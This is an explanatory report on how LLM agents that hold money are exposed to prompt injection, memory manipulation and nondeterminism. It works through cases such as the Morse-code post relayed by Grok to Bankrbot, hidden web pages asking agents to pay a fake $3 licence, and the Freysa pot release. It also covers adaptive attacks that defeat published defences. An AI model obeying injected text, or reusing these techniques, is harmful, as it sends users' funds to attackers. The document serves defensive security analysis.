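# Prompt injection, memory wiping and nondeterminism in AI agents that control money

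## How a language-model agent comes to control money

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a loop with tools. The model takes in text and outputs an action, and ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as more text. If one of the tools can send payments, the agent controls money. Its wallet, the account it spends from, may be an address on a blockchain (a public ledger maintained by many computers), a balance held with a payment company, or a card whose owner lets the agent use it.

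*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security in commerce, gives a narrower definition. Its "autonomous financial agent" holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions by itself, needs no human approval for each one, and interacts with outside systems such as exchanges and other agents. This excludes trading tools that wait for a person to confirm each order, as well as older trading bots, which follow fixed rules and contain no language model.

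Agents of this kind can lose money in ways that conventional payment software mostly does not. In prompt injection, the model treats text from someone without authority as an instruction. Someone can also plant false entries in the agent's stored memory (memory injection), or the agent can lose stored information (memory wiping). The same agent can also act differently on the same input from one run to the next (nondeterminism), so a passed test is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave than it appears.

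### The path of one payment

Suppose a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent finds a data service that charges five cents a query. The service takes payment through x402, a protocol named after the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence: the agent requests the data, the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms, the agent's software signs an authorization, and an intermediary puts the payment on the blockchain.

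Before the model chooses anything, software assembles its context, which is all the text the model sees when it makes that choice. The context contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, recalled memory and fetched data. The model chose to contact the service, but ordinary code decides how much of the reply goes into the context. In some designs, code handles the payment terms and the model never sees them. In the design described here, the terms go into the context too, so the model receives a single text that mixes the owner's words with a stranger's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, traces prompt injection to this lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Fetched data can also mislead the model when there is no attacker. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin,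 Wu and colleagues, 2026), which collected bug reports from projects that connect agents to blockchains, cites a prediction-market tool that returned old markets as if they were current.

The model then writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names the payment tool, the recipient, the amount and the currency. Writing this text does not itself move any money. For the payment, the model determines only whether to pay, whom to pay and how much.

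Ordinary code turns that text into a transaction. It reads the fields, converts the amount into the currency's units and adds technical details such as an expiry time. The usual currency is USDC, a token pegged to the US dollar. Its smallest unit is a millionth of a dollar, so five cents becomes 50,000 units. Mao and colleagues note that an agent may reason correctly and still produce a wrong transaction through an encoding or unit conversion error. Jin and colleagues cite a bug report about a wallet library that supplied a number in the wrong format, so the transaction was never sent. Missing security controls can do more harm, and they were the largest group in the bug reports Jin and colleagues classified, accounting for 118 of 377. One example was a tool that would run any command an agent passed to it. The reports describe missing safeguards, not completed thefts, but they show that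 one cannot assume the deterministic code checks what the model sends it.

The wallet software then signs the payment without involving the model. It uses a private key, which is a secret number, to produce a signature that covers the exact recipient and amount. Anyone can verify from the signature that the private key was used to sign these terms, but not why the payment was approved.

Finally, a facilitator, the intermediary in x402, submits the signed authorization to the blockchain and pays the network fee. It cannot redirect the money, because the signature covers the recipient. The network checks the signature and the balance, then moves the funds. A payment that an attacker induced also passes these checks. The server then releases the data, which enters the model's context, and the loop repeats.

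### Why hiding the key does not protect the money

Developers have good reason to keep the private key out of the model's context, because anyone who extracted it could empty the wallet at any time without using the agent. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade and post on social media, therefore keeps keys inside its plugins, where the model cannot read them.

The model can still call the plugin, which signs well-formed requests. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a Princeton-led study, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used a reply on the social network X to get an ElizaOS agent to send them real cryptocurrency without exposing the key.

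Mao and colleagues therefore list two separate attacks. In a "prompt-to-transaction" attack, injected text triggers a signed payment; in a "prompt-to-key" attack, it gets past the boundary that protects the key. Isolating the key defends against the second attack but does very little to prevent the first. To stop an unwanted payment, something other than the model has to examine the payment before it is signed with the key. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes the model and the software that orchestrates it, which fail in probabilistic, hard-to-predict ways, from the tools and the environment they run in, which suit conventional, deterministic controls. Those controls can determine how far the damage spreads.

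### The three risks in one formula

Patlan and colleagues offer a compact formal description of an agent, and it shows where each risk enters. At any moment the context is

*c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*)

where *p* is the user's prompt, *d* is external data, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h* is the history of past interactions. In the example, *p* is the request for a market report, *d* includes the data service's payment terms, *k* might hold the owner's standing rules, and *h* records earlier conversations and payments. The model is a function *M* that takes a context and returns a probability distribution over sequences of actions. *P*(*a* | *c*) stands for the probability of actions *a* in context *c*. For the five-cent payment, *M* might give 97 per cent to paying the right amount, 2 per cent to asking the user first and 1 per cent to paying a wrong amount (these numbers are invented for illustration).

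Injection alters a part of *c*. Malicious text in *p* is direct prompt injection, in *d* indirect prompt injection, and in *h* memory injection. The attacker succeeds if the altered context makes an action the user never authorised highly probable. Patlan and colleagues cap the size of the alteration, which is realistic because an attacker usually controls a web page or a message, not the whole context. *M* itself does not change, and the attacker does not need to break into the model, the wallet or the network, which all keep working as designed.

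Wiping removes part of *c*. Patlan and colleagues discuss manipulation rather than loss, but their notation can also describe loss, with *h* becoming a shorter history. If the missing part recorded that the agent had already paid an invoice, paying it again may be the most probable action, and a sensible one given the information left. This can happen without an attacker, through a crash, a reset, or compaction, in which software replaces older conversation with a summary because the context is nearly full.

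Even when the context *c* stays the same, an agent's action can vary because of the distribution *M*(*c*), how the computer calculates it and how the agent chooses a single action from it. Patlan and colleagues assume that the agent always takes the most probable sequence of actions. The same context then always yields the same payment if the computer calculates the same probabilities every time, but the calculation can vary slightly between runs. Agents in use often draw from the distribution at random instead. With the invented figures above, such an agent would pay a wrong amount about once in a hundred payments, and the chance of at least one such error in a hundred independent payments is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

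Patlan and colleagues add another equation, in which each action updates the context for the next step. An unlucky draw or a planted sentence can therefore become part of *h*, and the model may treat it as fact an hour or a month later.

### Why payments raise the stakes

A settled blockchain payment is final, unlike a bad paragraph, which an agent can rewrite. No bank or administrator can reverse the payment, so the payer gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it, and a thief cannot be expected to do so.

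With card payments, by contrast, a cardholder who finds a wrong charge can dispute it with the bank that issued the card, and the bank may recover the money from the merchant. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, builds on this arrangement. Its designers say it is needed partly to address who is accountable when an agent makes a mistaken purchase. The specification describes signed records of what the user authorised, called mandates, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute. Disputes are slow, though, and a cardholder may well lose one if the agent acted within the authority the cardholder gave it.

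Card fees make cards impractical for an agent's small purchases. Jin and colleagues cite a standard US online card rate of 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, while the mean x402 payment in their 30-day sample, collected on 3 August 2026, was 5.5 cents. The card fee on a payment of that size would be more than five times the price of the goods. The cheapest way for software to buy from software therefore has no dispute process, which leaves the least recourse to users who delegate the most small decisions.

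There is also less opportunity to catch an error before a payment goes through. Hodge (2026) observes in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-intelligence company TRM Labs, that in x402 the agent signs and the facilitator broadcasts with no review in between, which leaves no point for a confirmation step or a holding period. The payments are also too small to trigger most alarms based on value, while their number would set off most alarms based on count.

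### Four levels of autonomy

How much these dangers matter depends on what the owner lets the agent do on its own. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of permission, but the examples in the table are not theirs.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Advisory | Analyse and recommend; people take every action | A chatbot suggests selling a token, and the owner places the order |
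| 1. Supervised | Execute pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits; people approve exceptions | An agent buys one named pair of sneakers on release day if the price is under €250 |
| 2. Delegated | Execute a broad range of transactions within a policy; people review periodically | An agent buys data and computing power from many services on a monthly budget |
| 3. Fully autonomous | Run a portfolio or operation; people set only goals and constraints | An agent trades a portfolio of tokens around the clock |

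The sneaker example comes from *Agent Payments Protocol*, a guide to AP2 by the payment company Worldline. The buyer signs an authorization in advance and need not be present at the sale. Worldline calls this "delegated trust", but under the survey's definitions a single pre-approved purchase with a price limit belongs at Level 1. Such labels are loose, so anyone assessing an agent should look at the permissions behind them. PayPal's account of AP2 separates purchases in which the user is present and signs the finished cart from those in which the user is absent. The agent completes the purchase alone only when the user is absent.

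The same model can run at any of the four levels. A successful injection at Level 0 produces bad advice, which a person might notice, but at Level 3 it produces a settled payment.

The survey is less reliable on the payment protocols. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, as an interface for token operations that can limit an agent's spending and revoke its authority, and their proposed defences rely on those limits. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* instead defines three registries, for agents' identities, feedback on them and checks of their work, and contains no such interface. It describes payments as "orthogonal to this protocol and not covered here", so adopting it would not cap an agent's spending. The survey also presents AP2 as a research proposal in which agents negotiate over "payment intents", but the protocol's specification centres on mandates and receipts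 for a purchase and its payment. The survey's account of x402 matches the sequence that Ling and colleagues and Hodge describe. The errors do not affect the four levels, which do not depend on any particular protocol.

### Which agents hold money in late 2026

Some agents trade tokens from their own wallets, some pay other software for data and computing, and some shop on people's behalf through cards and merchant accounts. Blockchain activity is the easiest to observe. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offer tools to other agents, and found that 445 had sent transactions between January and the start of August 2026. About 15 per cent of the 87,359 transactions were trades, 23 per cent were transfers and 9 per cent were approvals, which permit another party or program to move the owner's tokens. The researchers could not classify just over half of the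 transactions.

Hodge reported on 9 September 2026 that about $52.7 million had passed through known x402 facilitators since May 2025, in 198.9 million settlements. After he removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with hardly any customers, $25.62 million remained. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. This may be an undercount, because he counts a wallet that keeps paying one fixed price as a simple script, and some real agents pay that way. Ling and colleagues, using a different method on one blockchain, found that about 85 per cent of 136.7 million settlements took place within single wallets or clusters of linked ones. Press reports that credit AI agents with the whole count, as wallstreet:online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* did in October 2026, therefore probably overstate how many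 payments agents make.

These figures measure money spent through one protocol, not all the money agents can access. Evidence on the latter is older and thinner. Patlan and colleagues cite more than $25 million in assets managed by all ElizaOS bots together, and a portfolio worth $37.5 million in December 2024 for Truth Terminal, an early agent known for its posts on X. If those numbers are even roughly right, more money is at risk in a small number of trading wallets than in the stream of five-cent payments.

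## Finding the paths by which outside text can trigger a payment

An attacker who wants an agent's money needs a place to put text that the agent will read and a payment tool that the agent can call afterward. Whoever secures the agent can list these places and tools and look for routes that connect them. The list tends to be longer than people expect because of how a model takes in text.

### Why injection works

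A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as numbers. The model receives the agent's context as one sequence of tokens and uses the whole sequence to compute how probable each possible next token is. It applies the same calculation to tokens from a stranger's web page as to tokens from the owner.

Reserved tokens in the context mark where the developer's instructions end and where a user's message or a tool's result begins, and developers train models to give little or no weight to instructions inside a tool's result. The model processes these markers in the same calculation as all the other tokens. Training makes the model less likely to act on a sentence in a fetched page, but no rule in the software sets that probability to zero.

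Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers inserted text from web forms directly into database commands, so a visitor could type a command where the form asked for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats only the first as a command. Widely used language models have no such separation, because one network reads both instructions and outside text.

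An agent also cannot ignore everything outsiders write. When it buys data, the seller supplies the price and the recipient, and the agent ought to act on them. A page can also steer an agent without containing any command. If a page says that a program needs a three-dollar licence, the agent cannot tell from the wording whether this is ordinary documentation or a false claim meant to trigger a payment. Filters that search for suspicious phrases can miss attacks too, because an attacker can put the same request into countless wordings, languages and codes, most of which a capable model can read.

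### Direct, indirect and relayed injection

Direct injection comes through the model's own interface, such as a chat window, so the attacker needs access to the agent. Indirect injection comes through third-party material, such as a website or an email, as SC Media explains in its coverage of attacks on web-browsing agents. The attacker then only needs the agent to read that material, and the person using the agent may never see the text that caused the payment.

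Freysa, a game that opened in November 2024, offered a prize for direct prompt injection. An agent guarded a pot of cryptocurrency that it was instructed never to release, and players paid a fee for each message they sent to persuade it to pay out. The first 481 messages failed. In the next, a player told the agent that its tool for outgoing transfers was meant for accepting incoming money, then offered a contribution, and the agent paid out the whole pot of about $47,000. The players had permission to attack, but the game showed that a long run of refusals does not make a wallet secure if anyone can keep trying.

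A relayed injection reaches the paying agent through another agent. The attacker gives text to agent A, which has no payment tool, and A's output then enters the context of agent B, which has one. In Patlan and colleagues' notation, an action of the first agent becomes part of the prompt *p* or the external data *d* of the second. Agent A may translate or tidy the text, which removes oddities that a filter in front of B might have caught. The text may also gain authority, because B's software receives it from a known account instead of a stranger. Computer scientists have long called a program in A's position a "confused deputy", because it holds an authority that the attacker lacks and is led to use it on the attacker's behalf.

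### The tracing procedure

The first step is to list every source of text that can enter the agent's context. These sources include web pages, emails and user messages, but also some that are easy to forget, such as error messages, product reviews, page metadata, the names of tokens that strangers send to the wallet, the agent's own stored notes and the output of other agents.

The list of sources also records who can write to each one. This includes any outsider who can cause particular words to appear there, by any means. Ownership is a poor guide to this. A company owns its support inbox, for example, but anyone with the address can send text to it.

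The second list contains every tool that moves money or changes permissions. This includes transfers, trades and token approvals, as well as any tool that adds a recipient to an allowlist, raises a limit, creates an access key or installs a plugin. Tools in the latter group don't move money themselves, but they can make the next payment possible. The list also needs to include tools that publish text, for example by posting or emailing it, if another agent might read the result.

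The next task is to mark each route from the first list to the second. If text from a source enters the context while the model can call a tool, a route connects them, even if they seem unrelated. An agent with three sources open to outsiders (web search, email and sellers' replies) and three sensitive tools (pay, approve and add a recipient) has 3 × 3 = 9 routes. If it also saves summaries of web pages to its memory, the memory becomes a fourth source that outsiders can influence, and the count rises to 12.

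A path comes off the map only when ordinary code blocks it, for example in a payment tool that rejects every recipient not on a fixed list. A developer instruction to ignore requests in web pages may be worth having, but the path stays on the map because the instruction only changes how likely the model is to follow those requests.

With several agents, the map becomes a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a place that holds text or a tool that acts on it, and an arrow runs from one point to another if text at the first can end up in the second. The tracer marks every point where a stranger can write, then follows the arrows and marks each point they reach until there are no new ones. Any marked tool that can move money or change permissions is exposed. A short program can do this marking for a large system in well under a second, but drawing the arrows correctly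 takes longer. The result shows where an attack could pass but not how likely it is to succeed, and it holds only for the version of the system that the tracer drew.

### The Grok and Bankrbot theft of May 2026

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it. Bankr is a service that trades, transfers and launches tokens in response to plain-language commands, which users can give by tagging its account, Bankrbot, in a post. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok had one. Over time, that wallet had accumulated DRB (DebtReliefBot), a token on the Base blockchain.

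On 4 May 2026 Bankrbot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet to an outside address. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft in four steps:

1. The wallet held a Bankr Club membership token, which widened what the wallet could transfer within Bankr.
2. The attacker posted a message on X with a payment instruction in Morse code, possibly with further formatting tricks.
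3. Grok decoded the message and published the result as a plain English reply that tagged Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

Anyone can look up the transfer on a public ledger. The account of the earlier steps comes from posts made at the time. The attacker's original post is gone, so CryptoSlate could not check its exact wording.

Sources differ on how the membership token got into the wallet. CryptoSlate describes an attacker who found it already there, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) says the attacker reportedly sent it. If the token was in the wallet before the attack, the wallet had wider permissions than it needed. If the attacker sent it, a stranger could change the permissions of someone else's wallet by sending it a token, and the trace needs an arrow from incoming tokens to wallet permissions,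 which most people would not think to draw. On many blockchains, anyone can send a token to any address without the recipient's consent.

Applied to Grok's wallet before the theft, the procedure gives a short map:

| What reaches Bankr | Who seems to control it | Who can influence it | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by Grok that tag Bankrbot | The holder of the Grok account | Anyone who gets Grok to repeat, translate or decode something | Transfers from Grok's wallet |
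| Membership token in Grok's wallet | The wallet's owner | Possibly anyone who has such a token to send | Wider transfer permissions |

The error is in the first row. 0xDeployer, a Bankr developer, explained that whoever controls an X account controls its Bankr wallet. This rule is fairly sensible for a person's account, because other people cannot make that person post a payment command. But Grok's account is meant to answer strangers, who can heavily influence what it posts. Bankr's software could therefore correctly identify a post as coming from Grok's account without establishing who wanted the payment.

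Grok may not have malfunctioned, since a user asked it to decode a message and it did. As CryptoSlate points out, a model can do ordinary work while the system around it gives its output too much authority. Stricter screening by Grok might have prevented this theft, but attackers could still have used the same path with a different encoding.

Estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate valued the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000 at the time, and the AI Incident Database gives about $200,000. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, gives $150,000–200,000 in its summary and $155,000–180,000 in its reasoning. Some variation is natural because each token was worth only five to seven thousandths of a cent and the price moved sharply when the recipient sold. 0xDeployer said that 80 per cent of the funds had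 come back. The recipient chose to return them, and no control in the system recovered the money. 0xDeployer also said that the DRB community would discuss the remaining 20 per cent, which the recipient reportedly kept as an informal reward for finding the flaw. On CryptoSlate's valuation, that share was worth $31,000 to $40,000.

Bankr had known about this route. According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of its agent contained a fixed block on replies from Grok, to stop one language model from passing injected commands to another. When the developers rewrote the agent, they did not carry the block over, which reopened the path, apparently without anyone noticing. Developers need to trace the paths again whenever they rewrite an agent. It also helps to record why each block exists, because a programmer who doesn't know the reason might mistake a line of code that ignores one particular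 account for clutter.

Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed owners to existing settings, including a switch that stops Bankr from acting on any X replies. Other automated accounts on X also repeat what strangers tell them, so the switch closes more routes than the block.

### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May 2026, about two weeks after the DRB theft, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets. It halted transactions and promised to reimburse the losses. Many readers took this for a repeat of the Grok attack because it involved the same service in the same month, and it may have been one. Bankr did not publish an attack path at the time, and two explanations are circulating.

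According to Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, as quoted in The Cryptonomist's *Bankr wallet exploit hits 14 wallets* (2026), the attacker used social engineering to exploit the "trust layer between automated agents", and an interaction between Grok and Bankrbot led to unauthorised signing. Bitcoinist (2026) also attributes this finding to him.

Yu Xian's original post, reproduced in The Merkle (2026), attributes the explanation to a reply from Bankrbot's own account, in a Chinese sentence before the English quotation. He then adds that the attack seems to have targeted Grok and Bankrbot, and compares it with the earlier theft. The same X account carries both the company's announcements and the agent's automatic answers, so an outsider cannot tell whether the reply came from an employee who had looked into the breach or from a language model. If a model generated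 it, the explanation that several outlets credit to a security expert started as chatbot output. Neither the reply nor Yu Xian's post identifies a message or transaction that would let others check the explanation.

This account also doesn't explain how a reply by Grok could have spent money from 14 other people's wallets. Bankr tied each wallet to one X account, so in the theft of 4 May, Grok's reply spent money from Grok's own wallet. To reach the other wallets, the attacker would have needed a further flaw in Bankr that let one account give orders for another, and a way past the new block on Grok. Both are possible, but nobody has shown that either existed.

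The other account is that the attacker had stolen keys. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones with a fresh seed phrase (the list of words from which wallet software derives the private key) on a clean device, revoke approvals and check for malware. According to The Cryptonomist, Bankr also warned that the attacker might already have a private key or seed phrase. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost the Ether in his wallet but kept his memecoins. He found no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account, which Bitcoinist says suggests the attacker got the keys another way. QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a monthly round-up by a firm that audits blockchain software, lists Bankr among the month's key compromises.

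None of this proves that keys were stolen. Companies advise customers to replace their wallets as a precaution, before anyone knows what happened. The missing login is equally consistent with an injected command on X, since such a command needs no login. QuillAudits gives no evidence for its classification. Privy, which supplies wallet infrastructure, states that Bankr runs on its server wallets, and the provider's servers normally hold the keys to such wallets. Malware on a customer's laptop would then find a key only if the customer had exported it, and it would be a slightly odd coincidence if 14 such customers were hit at once. A credential could conceivably have leaked from the service instead, though no source offers evidence of this.

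On balance, a stolen credential of some kind better explains how one attacker could reach wallets belonging to 14 separate owners, but the cause remains unsettled. The size of the loss is also uncertain. The Cryptonomist reports a total of $150,000, The Merkle reports at least $170,000, and Bitcoinist reports that some users claimed losses of up to $150,000 from a single wallet. Bitcoinist also mentions three addresses linked to the attacker that held $440,000, though not all of that money necessarily came from Bankr.

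If agents trusted each other too much, the map of text sources is missing a path from Grok's replies to other people's wallets. If someone stole the keys, the attacker signed the payments without using any model, and no map of text sources would have shown the danger.

### Web pages that ask agents to pay

The Grok theft required the attacker to target one wallet. Other attackers leave instructions on the open web and wait for agents to come across them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler that drew press coverage in July 2026, analyses two such campaigns.

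The first consists of fake documentation for a Python library. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that it would rank high when programmers or their agents looked for help with the library. A block of text placed far off the screen presents a $3 developer licence as the routine fix for an error message. People don't see this text, but software that reads the page's code does. The attacker repeated the offer in the page's structured metadata, which websites use to describe products to search engines. Some agents may give this metadata more weight than ordinary text. The page provides a card payment link and code for sending about 0.0012 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) to a fixed address. After payment, it displays a worthless access key, so the task appears complete to the agent. Ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub led to similar pages.

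The small price probably helps the attack succeed. An agent with a monthly budget for software and data may well be authorised to spend three dollars on a licence, and the request resembles the purchases its owner wants it to make. Such a payment would pass every check on amount and would not stand out in a list of expenses.

To test whether agents would fall for the attack, the researchers built one with tools for browsing and paying, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox without real funds. Of 26 models, four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Llama models date from 2024. About 15 per cent of the models therefore paid, but an attack success rate would measure the share of attempts that succeeded. Zscaler does not give the number of runs for each model, so a model that did not pay in one run might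 have paid in another. The researchers also told the agent to work independently and choose which tools to use, so the test is better suited to finding the worst case than to estimating what a typical agent would do.

The second campaign uses a look-alike of the website DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that instructs models to rank the fake as the official site. The researchers removed the payment tool and asked models to judge which addresses were trustworthy. With the real DeBank site in the context, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the context held other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the fake page was the only source. Such a page could lead to a payment without mentioning one, because an agent that records the wrong address as genuine may later send its owner, or its own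 wallet, to that address.

Zscaler's tests show that the pages exist and that some models pay in a laboratory, but its report documents no payment by an agent in actual use. Zscaler nonetheless concludes that the tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than those requested on the page, and the researchers suspect it came from earlier, unrelated attacks. Card payments leave no public trace, so an agent may have bought the licence without anyone outside the payment company being able to see it.

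Some secondary accounts lost this distinction within days. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (OECD, 2026), has an AI-generated summary saying that the campaigns caused agents to make unauthorised payments, "resulting in financial losses". *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), an Infosecurity Magazine article, correctly describes the same findings as results from Zscaler's own sandboxed tests. Anyone using the monitor to count thefts would include one that nobody has shown to have happened.

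### The 55 ETH that moved from one incident to another

A more complicated case is the loss of about 55 ETH described in *ElizaOS AI Agent Tricked Into Sending 55 ETH*, a page by the security vendor PointGuard AI. PointGuard AI attributes the loss to memory injection. It says attackers put false information into the stored memory of an agent built on ElizaOS, which then sent 55.5 ETH as if the payment had been authorised. It dates the disclosure to mid-2025, says the exploit required no stolen credentials or server access, and rates the incident's severity at 7.1 out of 10.

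Patlan and colleagues demonstrated memory injection on ElizaOS with real cryptocurrency, but only in a research test. The sum matches a different event on 18 March 2025, when AIXBT, an automated commentator on cryptocurrency markets, lost roughly 55 ETH, then worth about $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) describes AIXBT as built on Virtuals Protocol, not on ElizaOS. The bot's maintainer, who goes by 0rxbt, called the loss a "dashboard access hack" and said that it was "not a result of agent manipulation". The attacker had got into the operators' control panel, and the team then paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys.

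The amount from AIXBT's loss most likely became attached to the ElizaOS research as the story was retold, though no source states outright that PointGuard AI mixed up the two. AIXBT lost close to the sum the vendor reports a few months before the researchers' demonstration, and the vendor's page identifies neither a victim nor a transaction. A mix-up is therefore much more likely than a second theft of nearly the same amount.

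The AIXBT reports are also somewhat inconsistent. The Block reports the maintainer's denial, then supposes that the attacker coaxed the bot through a series of social media posts. The OECD's monitor entry *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) describes unauthorised access to the dashboard and malicious prompts that triggered the transfer. The access and the prompts are consistent if the attacker used the dashboard to enter two malicious replies, which the bot then acted on. In that case a prompt did trigger the payment, but the attacker could enter it only after an ordinary break-in.

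The Merkle's article on the 14 Bankr wallets similarly mixes up two incidents, describing Morse code as part of that breach when the Morse message belongs to the DRB theft two weeks earlier. Repetition of a claim adds little support when one outlet relies on another. The Russian outlet The Insider bases its account of the DRB theft on CryptoSlate's, so the two count as one source for the claim that the block on Grok's replies was lost.

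Labels of this kind affect what people repair. A map of AIXBT would list the operator dashboard as a text source marked "operators only", and the theft showed that this entry was wrong. A stronger login on the dashboard, or a wallet that the dashboard could not reach, would have addressed the fault. A developer who learned of the 55 ETH theft from the vendor's page would instead work on checking the agent's memory, and an attacker could still get in through the dashboard.

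## Keeping untrusted text away from payment decisions

After mapping the injection paths, a developer can defend each one in two ways. The first is to use warnings, training or filters to make the model less likely to obey a stranger's text, which researchers often call a model-level defence. The second, a system-level defence, is to assume the model will sometimes obey such text and build the surrounding software so that this does not cause a payment. Model-level defences are easy to add but have performed poorly against determined attackers. System-level defences have performed better, but they considerably limit what the agent can do.

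### Making the model less likely to obey

The model-level defences that take the least work change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to the context so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, in case the model has lost track of it. Other defences, such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, change the model itself by training it on injected text so that it carries on with the user's task.

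Detectors are separate programs, usually small language models trained to classify text, that block anything resembling an injection. Data Sentinel instead gives a model the incoming text with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text. MELON runs the agent a second time on the same fetched data, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the fetched data.

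None of these defences rules out an unauthorised payment. Their value depends on how much less likely they make one, and on whether an attacker can make it more likely again by rewriting the untrusted text.

### How AgentDojo scores an attack

Many published figures on prompt injection come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Each environment has working tools, ordinary user tasks and attacker goals. The emails, files and web pages contain placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, and each test fills them with an injection.

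The bank environment has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals. One task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same environment, which gives 144 test cases for the bank and 629 across all four environments.

Ordinary code scores each run by comparing the environment before and after it, for instance by checking whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a text that diverts the agent might divert the judge too. The code produces three figures:

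- Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

A defence needs all three, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero and is useless.

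In 2024, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases, and a detector reduced this to 8 per cent. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even after accepting it. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In October 2026, Hempel, Loose and colleagues reported in *Kairos* an attack success rate of 47.0 per cent on AgentDojo for an agent with no added defence. The models and attacks differ too much between the two results to show a trend, but agents without protection remain vulnerable.

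The AgentDojo benchmark comes with a few ready-made attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular one, so they designed AgentDojo to let researchers add attacks aimed at each new defence. Many researchers ran only the ready-made attacks and reported attack success rates close to zero.

### What happened when attackers adapted

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who could revise their text. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote candidate injections, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best candidates to write new ones. In one version a language model suggested the changes, and in another the researchers also retrained the attacking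 model during the attack. More than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% for each |
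| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Detector with a second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the two prompt defences and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel had a different test, in which the attacker tried to switch the model from its assigned classification task to another. The attack worked, and the model did the substituted task with more than 80 per cent accuracy. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user, trying to get forbidden output. Attacks on them succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time.

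Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. Some presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted, like the fake licence page that Zscaler found. Repeating the user's request does little against this, because the attacker's task appears to serve that request. These texts are also hard to detect, because real companies have procedures that require one step before another. A detector that blocked more of the attacks would also block more legitimate texts.

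People did better than the automated search. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. People produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

These rates measure how often a persistent search finds an attack that works, so they are much higher than the chance that one malicious email will work. Nasr and colleagues also gave their search information that an outsider may lack, such as a detector's confidence score after each attempt. They caution against ranking the defences by these rates, because the test set-ups differed. Still, an attacker who gets a copy of a detector can practise on it privately, and if the agent pays from a public blockchain address, anyone can see whether an attempt worked.

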